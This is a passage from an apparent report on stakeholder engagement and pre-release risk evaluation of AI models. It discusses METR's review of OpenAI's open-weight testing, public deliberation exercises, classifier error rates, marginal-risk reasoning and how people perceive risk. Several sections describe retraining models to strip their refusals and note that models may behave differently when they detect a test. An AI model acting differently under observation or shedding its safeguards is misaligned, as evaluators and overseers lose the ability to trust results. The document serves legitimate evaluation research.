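ProtocolQA received this attention because a model's score on it might determine whether the model counted as High. METR pointed out that o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. One of the reviewers' recommendations was to strengthen the test, while another was to stop relying on it.

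OpenAI and METR disagree slightly about how much of the advice OpenAI took. METR made 17 of the recommendations. It noted that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of them, but METR's own table shows eight. The difference may be due to the criteria for High capability, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR regarded as only partially addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

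This omission is serious because readers can see that the model scored below o3 on most of the biology tests, but not what score would have stopped the release. OpenAI did not act on 11 recommendations and publicly explained its refusal of only the three urgent ones, though METR did receive reasons for the refusals that concerned it.

METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, because the company treats drafts as confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that outside assessors generally sign such agreements. OpenAI offers them payment, which some decline, and says the payment never depends on the results. These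 payment terms remove one obvious way to influence an assessor, but a company with a right of approval can still prevent embarrassing details from being published.

OpenAI preferred a review of its methods to a fully independent test because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to retrain a model on this scale. That is a fair reason, and SecureBio separately tested the retrained model on biological tasks. The review improved the evidence, but OpenAI still made the decision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability, and the company released it. METR's participation does not imply that it endorsed the release.

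OpenAI has used specialists differently for hosted models. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. The panel rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This simple form of elicitation, a structured way of asking people for judgements, can capture practical knowledge that a fixed set of test questions misses, although a specialist may find it hard to imagine how a novice would use the model's answers.

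### What developers have asked the public

Developers have consulted much larger groups of non-specialists. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in such a forum complete a survey, read background material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. They then retake the survey to show how their opinions have shifted. This forum considered how chatbots should give guidance and how humanlike they should be. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or act like a human, as long as users knew.

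In its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, also published in October 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to try to train a model directly on public opinion. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, using software designed to find agreement between groups with different opinions. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written.

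The company then trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. That model was experimental, but Anthropic later used a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, in training Claude 3. The sample was entirely American, so the results offer little guidance on what users elsewhere want.

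For its collective alignment work, published in August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked alternative answers to sensitive requests and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Where the two conflicted, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

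Each of these exercises asked people how a model should behave, but none asked whether the developer should release one, to whom, or in what form. For the invented coding model, a question about behaviour might be whether it should explain a software flaw before repairing it. A question about release might be whether attackers' likely use of downloadable weights outweighs the benefit to researchers, or how long maintainers need to repair their programs before access widens. The 40 general users could answer the behaviour question after a few minutes with a demo, but answering the release questions requires information about attackers and maintainers that the laboratory would have to provide.

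This helps explain why developers prefer to ask about behaviour. They can change a written principle after a survey, while a release date involves competitors, investors and confidential test results. But a developer could describe several release options in general terms without revealing confidential information. More than 1,500 people discussed chatbots at the Meta forum with the help of briefing material, so the subject's difficulty alone doesn't justify leaving the public out.

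Opinions about how a model should behave still have some bearing on release. Suppose people accept a humanlike chatbot only if it tells users that it is a machine. A developer can enforce that condition with hosted access but not with open weights, so this opinion would allow hosted access and count against releasing the weights. The developer would have to draw that conclusion from the survey on its own, and participants would not have said how much the risk of someone removing the disclosure mattered to them.

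### Selective, late or without influence

In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI*, Tina Park (2025), who leads inclusive research at Partnership on AI, set out several objections to how companies engage stakeholders. Park wrote that large technology companies have great freedom to decide how they develop AI, including whom they involve. Participants may see none of their input in the final product and feel they wasted their time. Engagement can also exploit the unpaid thinking of marginalised communities, or serve as "ethics-washing", which makes a harmful product look socially responsible.

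The charge of selectivity fits the cases above fairly well. DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all chose their own advisers, and biosecurity specialists were prominent among them. OpenAI does not seem to have favoured friendly reviewers, since METR publicly criticised its undisclosed thresholds. But choosing experts carefully doesn't help indirect stakeholders whom nobody invites. In these accounts, the people who would suffer from a biological attack were represented only in so far as the specialists spoke for them. It is hard to say who should have represented them, because almost everyone is at risk.

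In some of these cases, outside input came early or still had an effect when it came late. DeepMind began its AlphaFold 2 discussions well before the release, and OpenAI's reviewers commented before the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. Scientists objected to the AlphaFold 3 server too late to shape its launch, but they still changed the terms of access. Advice can also be early for one decision and late for another. By the time METR saw the draft paper, OpenAI was already preparing an open-weight release and asked how to test the model rather than whether to publish it.

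Specialists changed what DeepMind put in the AlphaFold database and how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but neither company reported that outside advice had stopped or postponed a release. The advisers may have been satisfied, as they apparently were with AlphaFold 2. The companies may also not have asked them whether the models should be released.

Both stakeholders and developers recognise these difficulties. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide from a European civil society organisation and a specialist in technology and trust, lists the worries of each. Some stakeholders expect another box-ticking exercise and say they never learn what happens to their input. Developers worry that outsiders don't know enough, that engagement will double the time needed, or that critics will keep demanding more. Time can be a real constraint. OpenAI's limit of 14 business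 days ruled out even useful recommendations if they needed a longer study.

### Better practice, and how far anyone has tested it

ECNL and SocietyInside recommend practices that address each of these complaints. To make participation less selective, a developer should begin with the people a system affects most and work outwards. If it cannot reach them, it can ask relatives, researchers or organisations that represent them, but it should remember that these are proxies. It should pay participants for their time, cover costs such as travel, and consider using an independent facilitator they trust. Stakeholders should also help write the briefing material, because slanted information can determine the outcome before the discussion starts.

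To avoid consulting people too late, developers should involve them while still defining the problem, and again during design, testing and use. To give participants influence, the guide recommends stating in advance what they can and cannot change. Afterwards the developer should report what it changed, explain its refusals, and give people a chance to respond before deployment. OpenAI's published list of adopted and refused recommendations comes closer to this than DeepMind's accounts do, although it gives no reasons for eight of the refusals.

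Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* describes methods ranging from interviews and focus groups to community advisory boards. In a diary study, for example, people use a product over a long period and record what they notice, which could reveal effects that a single test session would miss. Another example is consulting workers and labour organisations before introducing automation, to uncover threats to jobs and rights. The guidance supports its claims that engagement improves products and increases trust with illustrations, such as the wide usefulness of closed captions, but does not compare products developed with and without engagement.

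More than 300 individuals and groups helped develop ECNL's framework, which ECNL piloted in 2023 and 2024 with the social media platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam. The Discord pilot concerned models for detecting abusive and harassing content, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL worked directly with engineers as well as policy staff, which allowed frank discussion of technical limits. By the end, Discord had committed to using the feedback and reporting on changes. This commitment is weaker evidence than completed changes would be, and ECNL stressed that the pilot was not an audit.

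Indirect stakeholders influenced the design of Amsterdam's "scan bikes", which carry an image recognition system through public spaces. While the city was developing the bikes, a citizens' panel recommended lights and recognisable stickers so that people could tell what the bikes were, and the city added them. Residents also said that the existing ways of contacting the city did not suit everyone, and some preferred WhatsApp or email.

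Both pilots concerned a particular product with a fairly clear purpose and an identifiable group of affected people, not the release of a general-purpose model. ECNL, which helped create the framework, also wrote the account of the results, and nobody ran a comparable project without the framework. The pilots show that organisations can carry out the recommended practices and that some advice gets used, but not that the practices lead to better decisions or satisfy people whose advice the organisation rejects.

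ECNL also found that early discussions allowed more influence, but that the developer had less concrete information to share about the product. This problem is likely to be worse with a general-purpose model, because its abilities may remain uncertain until training has finished. The laboratory with the coding model could ask its 15 maintainers early on how much warning they need before a release, but it would have to return to them once tests showed what kinds of flaws the model could find.

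Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, an organisation that advises companies, suggests in the ECNL guide that fast-moving developers make more use of their existing user research. That would save time, since the staff and procedures are already in place. But developers normally recruit users for this research, so the laboratory with the coding model would have to deliberately include the maintainers.

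## Technical input: what tests can and cannot tell a deliberation

Once the maintainers tell the laboratory what worries them about the coding model, the laboratory's engineers can try to measure the danger. In value-sensitive design, this is called technical inquiry. Its results depend heavily on how the engineers turn a worry into something they can count.

### From a worry to a test

Before a laboratory can test a reasonable worry like "Attackers will find our flaws before we do," it has to name the harm, the person using the model, what to compare the model with, and the result that would change its decision.

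The harm here is a working attack on software that the maintainers have not yet repaired. It is harder to choose which user the test should assume. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have about as much expertise and computing power as the original developer. With open weights, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A test of what ordinary users can do with the original version would miss that danger.

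The laboratory could compare the model with the flaw-finding programs and downloadable models that attackers already have. Suppose the maintainers supply old versions of their software containing 50 flaws that they found and fixed after the laboratory had collected its training data. Existing tools can exploit 10. Before testing the model, the laboratory and the maintainers agree that the laboratory won't publish the weights if the model exploits more than 15. Engineers can count the successful attacks, but the choice of 15 is a value judgement about how much extra danger the maintainers should have to bear. Agreeing on the limit beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

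Other concerns about the coding model need different tests, and so do the hopes people have for it.

| Concern or hope | User | Comparison | Result that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers fear a flood of worthless reports | Someone who forwards the model's findings unchecked | Reports written without the model | Maintainers spend more hours per real flaw than before |
| General users fear repairs they cannot check | Someone without training | The same person using existing tools | Users accept more faulty repairs |
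| Developers hope for faster repairs | A working programmer | The same tasks without the model | The time saved disappears once reviewers correct the mistakes |

Some concerns don't translate into a test at all. No measurement will show who ought to take the blame for a faulty repair.

### The 2021 chatbot tests

Dinan and colleagues built their software tests around three ways a chatbot can do harm: producing offensive language itself, responding badly to a user's offensive remark, and giving unsafe advice in an emergency. They supplied automatic tests for the first two. They supplied none for the third, the danger most likely to injure someone physically, because they knew of no openly available tool that could detect conversations about emergencies.

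In a test for offensive language, each chatbot received 180 messages in each of four settings, which ranged from pleasant small talk to deliberate provocation. Three tools then checked the replies: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier trained to spot remarks unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger, and Perspective, an online service that scores toxicity. In the "unsafe" setting, where the messages were offensive, at least one tool flagged 73 of the 180 replies from OpenAI's GPT-2 (40.56%), but all three flagged only 6 (3.33%).

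Either number could appear in a summary as the share of unsafe replies. The tools disagreed partly because they detect different things. A word list misses a cruel reply that contains none of its words. The classifier flagged a chatbot's remark that it was "more of a whiskey guy", possibly because the stranger it was talking to might be under age.

To find out how far to trust each tool, the team ran all three on a separate set of 500 remarks that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The remarks came from conversations between people and chatbots, not from GPT-2's replies. Precision is the share of flagged remarks that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe remarks that the tool flags. The published percentages imply that 217 of the 500 remarks were unsafe, which gives the counts below.

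| Tool | Remarks flagged | Flagged correctly | Unsafe remarks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 15 | 202 | 93.75% | 6.91% |
| Safety classifier | 152 | 107 | 110 | 70.39% | 49.31% |
| Perspective | 91 | 75 | 142 | 82.42% | 34.56% |

The word list is almost always right when it flags a remark, but it misses nearly all the unsafe ones. Replacing it with the safety classifier would catch 92 more unsafe remarks and wrongly flag 44 more safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. Dinan and colleagues suggest favouring recall when the aim is to stop a chatbot saying something inappropriate, and precision when the aim is to identify abusive users, because a false alarm would then mean accusing an innocent person.

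Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on widely used hate-speech data labelled tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The word list includes "twink", a term used among gay men, so using the list as a filter could restrict ordinary conversation in LGBTQ+ communities. An engineer can report these error rates, but the people who would be insulted or silenced have at least as good a claim as the engineer to say which errors matter more.

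A further test asked whether chatbots agreed with insults about social groups. Three of the researchers labelled 75 replies by hand and mostly gave the same answers. But all three concluded that whether a chatbot agreed with an insult was a poor measure of whether its reply was appropriate. "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't endorse an insult, but it may still be the wrong response to one. Small changes in wording also affected the replies. The team phrased each insult in three ways, such as "X are Y" and "I think X are Y". For the smaller version of Facebook's BlenderBot, a tool that measures positive or negative tone rated all three replies the same only 28.82% of the time.

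The tests were in English and relied largely on annotators in the United States. Dinan and colleagues recommended the tests only as a first pass and told researchers to read the replies as well as the scores. The figures are for chatbots from 2021 and are of little use for judging current ones, but developers still have to decide which errors to tolerate.

### Four kinds of evidence before a release

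*Capability tests* measure what a model can do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released that November. A version without its biological classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. The score was roughly three points above that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a leap in biological ability.

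*Uplift trials* measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group the model, let another group use only ordinary tools such as web search, and compare how well each does. This comes closer to the question stakeholders care about, because a model can answer hard questions without making a novice any more capable. But the published examples that shaped the debate over open weights are old. In a summary of their research for general readers, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2023 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of what a malicious user could learn about dangerous pathogens from an open model, which did not compare the model with the internet. RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI then made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet.

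Those results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern models available by early 2024 and cover only information gathering, which is one part of an attack. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove there was none. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 would need a new trial to make the same claim.

*Safeguard tests* measure how well a model's protections work. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade DNA synthesis screening. The full set of production safeguards blocked 100% of these requests. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1%, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused 100% less than three weeks before the model's release. The model's own refusals matter because attackers may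 get around the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

A model could refuse every dangerous request by refusing everything, so a safeguard test also needs harmless requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. A developer has to decide how many researchers with legitimate questions it is willing to turn away to stop one more dangerous request.

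*Worst-case tests* measure what a model can do after an attacker has retrained it, as in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it on expert data to solve biology problems with a web browser.

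The retrained gpt-oss model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the team's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

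Developers have since repeated the approach. Before publishing the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran a worst-case retraining study and its own safety tests, and gave four outside organisations early access. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Attackers may not need much skill to remove safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said her team found it trivial and cheap to remove them from several open-weight models. Establishing the most that a skilled attacker could achieve is much harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still don't know how to estimate this rigorously under realistic conditions.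 A worst-case test shows only what its testers managed, and someone with more time or a better method might achieve more.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what other available tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it, adapted from computer security, and applies them to cases including fake sexual images of real people.

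The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out. In this case, the threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups who make sexualised images of people they know or of public figures. The second step is to establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The third step is to identify existing defences. For example, social media platforms can remove such images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.

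They consider the evidence of marginal risk only after this groundwork. Users can retrain open image generators to depict a particular person and share the retrained versions, which makes creating such images far easier for non-experts than using Photoshop. A developer can place limits on a hosted model, but users can easily get round them on an open one. The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so they generally cannot be contained, though platforms could still act against specially tailored versions and the images themselves. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, better safeguards on future models would not stop people misusing those already released. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

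By contrast, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low in their other worked case, the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to repair their systems first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

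That assumption now needs checking. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's report from April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The report doesn't establish how much risk open weights add, because Mythos was not an open-weight model and defenders can benefit from the same abilities. Still, the laboratory with the coding model could not reassure its maintainers by citing a conclusion from 2024. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, so it is clear which part of the analysis to redo.

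The framework also helps explain why researchers had disagreed. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong. They also said that the framework cannot settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

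### Whether small increments add up

One objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that adding minor marginal risks indefinitely could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Suppose developers may release any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 5% relative to the most dangerous model already available. After 20 successive releases that each use the full allowance, the chance would be about 2.65 times as high as at the start.

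The choice of baseline causes the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparing it with the most risk-enabling models already available. The second baseline rises whenever a more risk-enabling model is released. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, a lead of three to five points looked small, but the next developer could then use gpt-oss as the baseline.

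The objection does not apply to models that give attackers nothing they didn't have, since even twenty of them would add no misuse risk. Defences can also improve between releases, which the *International AI Safety Report* notes could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. In the example above, the total would stay level if each round of repairs and screening cancelled out the 5%. But a developer would need evidence that this was happening, and the defenders may be volunteers like the 15 maintainers.

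Some harms grow even when a model's capabilities don't. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. A company that weakens its protections because a competitor has done so may therefore cause additional harm, even if both models are equally capable.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that such a baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one may deprive researchers of it without protecting anybody. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* replies that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should coordinate to avoid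 unacceptable risks. More testing won't resolve this disagreement because it is a moral one.

The objection holds against a moving baseline used alone, but a developer can answer much of it by reporting two comparisons. Comparing the model with those already available shows what withholding it would achieve, and comparing it with a fixed date shows how far the total has risen. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed which releases are acceptable.

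### Why results may not carry over to real use

A test covers a particular version of a model in a particular setting. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about settings that weren't tested. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

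Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra also lists this awareness as a limitation of its tests of whether the model behaves as intended. An engineer might see the coding model show perfect restraint in a test environment and still learn little about what it would do on a customer's computer.

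A high score may reflect memory if the questions were in the training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company built a new test because of this concern, using 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The results it reports for Astra are for a special level of access, not the default version, so they show what approved security specialists could do and may overstate what the general public could do.

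Even an accurate test usually covers only some of the steps that lead to harm. Guerra pointed out that a biological attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers cannot safely test that whole sequence, so they rely on what she called "snapshots". A model could do well on every snapshot and still give little help to an attacker who lacks laboratory skills. It could also help in ways no test covered, such as keeping a discouraged attacker motivated.

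Time limits make these gaps harder to close. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days to test an Astra model, though OpenAI had agreed to five. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If testers find nothing dangerous in four days, a reader should give that less weight than the same result after a month.

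None of the evaluators concluded that testing was pointless. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, called the results among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal, which he called really good news. Tests can therefore support a specific conclusion about a model even when they can't show that it is safe in general.

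### Explaining a result to people outside the field

Participants in a deliberation need to know how a test was run as well as its results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on a virology test on which experts scored 21.6%, but the tested version lacked its biological classifiers, and the score leaves out questions the model refused. The result therefore doesn't show that the public now has access to a model three times as good as a virologist. The test also consists of questions, so it doesn't measure whether a novice could carry out the work. The score without classifiers is still relevant because safeguards can fail.

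Developers often leave out details like these. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared published reports with a list of what they should disclose. For ProtocolQA, the test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. For a test of long-form questions about biological risk, it met 8 of 22. Non-specialists can't fill in the missing information, and specialists often can't either.

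The laboratory could tell the maintainers what they need to know about the coding model in a few sentences. With its safeguards removed, the model exploited 13 of the 50 flaws, while existing tools exploited 10. The agreed limit was 15. Two engineers spent two weeks on the test, did not try retraining the model to attack software, and tested only programs written in two common languages. A maintainer doesn't need to understand how the model works to ask whether a determined attacker with three months and a retrained copy would have exploited more than 15.

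## Asking people to judge risks and values

The laboratory's test of the coding model didn't show what an attacker could do with a retrained copy and more time, so somebody has to estimate it. Even a good estimate isn't enough to decide whether to publish the weights, because people who agree about the chance of an attack can still disagree about how much risk the maintainers should bear.

### Estimates of fact and judgements of value

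Some questions about a release are factual, such as how likely attackers are to use the published weights to disrupt at least 100 organisations within a year. Nobody knows the answer when the laboratory has to decide, but later events could show whose estimate was closest. Other questions require value judgements, such as how bad that disruption would be and what benefits would justify the risk. Nothing that happens during the year can prove an answer to those questions right.

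A survey can easily mix judgments about risks with judgments about values. Suppose the laboratory asks people to rate how risky open weights are from 1 to 5. Someone who answers 4 might expect attacks, or think them unlikely but terrible, or object that the maintainers never agreed to the danger. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) raises this problem about a German survey that asked people to rate the risk of AI deciding legal cases. People who gave a high rating could fear wrongful convictions, fear discrimination or believe that judges need empathy, and a developer would respond to each concern differently.

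Careful surveys of specialists can have the same problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The answers combine forecasts with value judgments, because experts had to decide which losses of privacy or rights belonged in the same category as a million deaths. Two experts who expected the same events could therefore give different percentages.

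Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest a separate study to agree on a scale. Until then, readers need to interpret the results carefully. For example, the panel's average estimate of 21% for a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths.

The laboratory can avoid much of the confusion by asking specialists how likely a precisely described event is, then separately asking stakeholders how bad it would be. The first question still involves some value judgement, because whoever chooses "100 organisations" and "a year" decides which harms count. An attack that ruined three hospitals, for example, would not count. The maintainers could help choose the threshold before any specialist sees the question.

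### How people perceive risk

Psychologists have found several patterns in how people judge risks, and Dinan and colleagues advise developers to watch for them in themselves and in the people they survey. The evidence is much stronger for some patterns than for others.

Many people find probabilities hard to use. In a small experiment by Peters and colleagues (2006), participants chose which of two bowls they would rather draw from to win a prize. One bowl had 9 winning jelly beans out of 100 and the other had 1 out of 10. About a third of the less numerate participants chose the first bowl, which had more winning beans but worse odds, compared with about 5% of the more numerate. A laboratory that describes one risk as "1 in 200" and another as "3 in 1,000" may lead people to make the same mistake. It can avoid this by using the same denominator throughout.

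Vivid stories may influence people more than statistics do, although the evidence has weakened. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found a correlation of only about 0.05 across such experiments, and Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 people. A developer therefore has little basis for assuming that one victim's story will distort a consultation. The story may also contain information that the statistics leave out, such as how long a hospital took to recover from an attack.

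The finding that people merge risk and benefit into one overall feeling has better support. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that a technology was highly beneficial tended to lower their estimate of its risk, even though they had learned nothing about the risk. Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found the same pattern. A polished demo of the coding model could therefore make general users less worried about attackers without telling them anything about attackers, which is a reason to ask about the danger before showing the demo.

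In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a similar association for AI. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71. Members of the public who saw more risk generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. A survey that asks only about risk may therefore largely measure whether people like AI. The correlation doesn't prove that the public was confused, though, because someone may have good reasons for thinking a technology both dangerous and useless.

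Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. Gal and Rucker (2018) disputed that people are loss averse in general, but Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a similar average of just under 2. Dinan and colleagues conclude that a system's benefits must considerably outweigh its costs before it appeals to people, and that users may reject even a small increase in errors unless they see a large improvement in return.

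That conclusion may be too general for release decisions. Many of the experiments used small gambles for money, which are weak evidence of how many faster repairs would make up for one attack. Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefit predicted people's overall opinion of AI about twice as strongly as perceived risk did among the public, and about three times as strongly among the experts. These weights come from rating scales and don't measure loss aversion directly, but they suggest that people judging AI don't always focus mainly on what could go wrong.

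Risk ratings also vary between demographic groups. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed about 1,500 Americans on environmental health hazards and found that white men rated the risks lower than white women and non-white men and women did. Roughly 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low, accounted for most of the difference. Kahan and colleagues (2007) later traced much of the effect to people's views on hierarchy and individual freedom, so sex and race may partly stand in for outlook and social position.

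The make-up of a panel can affect its answers. Men made up 68% of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues and 78% of those surveyed by Brauner and colleagues. The public sample in the German study was almost evenly split between men and women and had a median age of 51, compared with 36.5 for the experts. Some of the differences that seem to come from expertise may come from sex or age.

### When a different answer is a mistake

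The German public rated the scenarios' risk at 34.7 on average and their benefit at −5.2, on a scale from −100 to +100. Experts rated the risk lower, at 19.3, and the benefit higher, at 15.3. A developer might conclude that the public needs educating, which is sometimes true. For example, a general user might believe that the coding model can break into any bank in seconds, when the test results show that it can't.

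In a 1987 review, Slovic described research in which laypeople and experts gave broadly similar estimates of yearly deaths from various hazards but sharply different ratings of how risky those hazards were. Experts' risk ratings closely followed the death toll. Laypeople also considered whether a hazard could cause a disaster, whether the people exposed had chosen it and whether it threatened future generations. Correcting laypeople's estimates of deaths would therefore not have removed the disagreement.

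Brauner and colleagues cite similar findings on nanotechnology and nuclear waste, where values explained some of the gap between experts and the public. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, contrary to what we would expect if concern came from ignorance.

The developer can ask for an estimate and the reasons behind it, provide the relevant evidence, and then ask again. If someone's estimate changes but their objection remains, the objection probably doesn't depend on the estimate. A maintainer might accept that the chance of a serious attack is only 1% and still oppose open weights because they think volunteers shouldn't have to bear the burden of other people's research. The developer could find that argument unconvincing, but couldn't call it a factual error.

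Two groups can also disagree about both facts and values. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a survey in which American voters considered societal-scale risks from AI more likely and more impactful than experts did. More evidence might show which group judged the likelihood more accurately. On impact, the groups could disagree partly about how many people would suffer and partly about how much that suffering matters. In the Delphi survey, Saeri and colleagues also distinguish factual from moral disagreements. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, but experts who disagree about whether data-centre owners should be responsible for it differ mainly in their moral views.

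Even an unfounded fear can do harm. Dinan and colleagues imagine a parent whose health suffers from worrying that a companion chatbot is leaving their child unable to make human friends, although studies find no such effect. This harm doesn't necessarily mean the developer should withhold the chatbot, because clear information might relieve the worry with fewer drawbacks. But misinformation about vaccines shows that people don't always change their minds when they see the evidence.

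### The Delphi method

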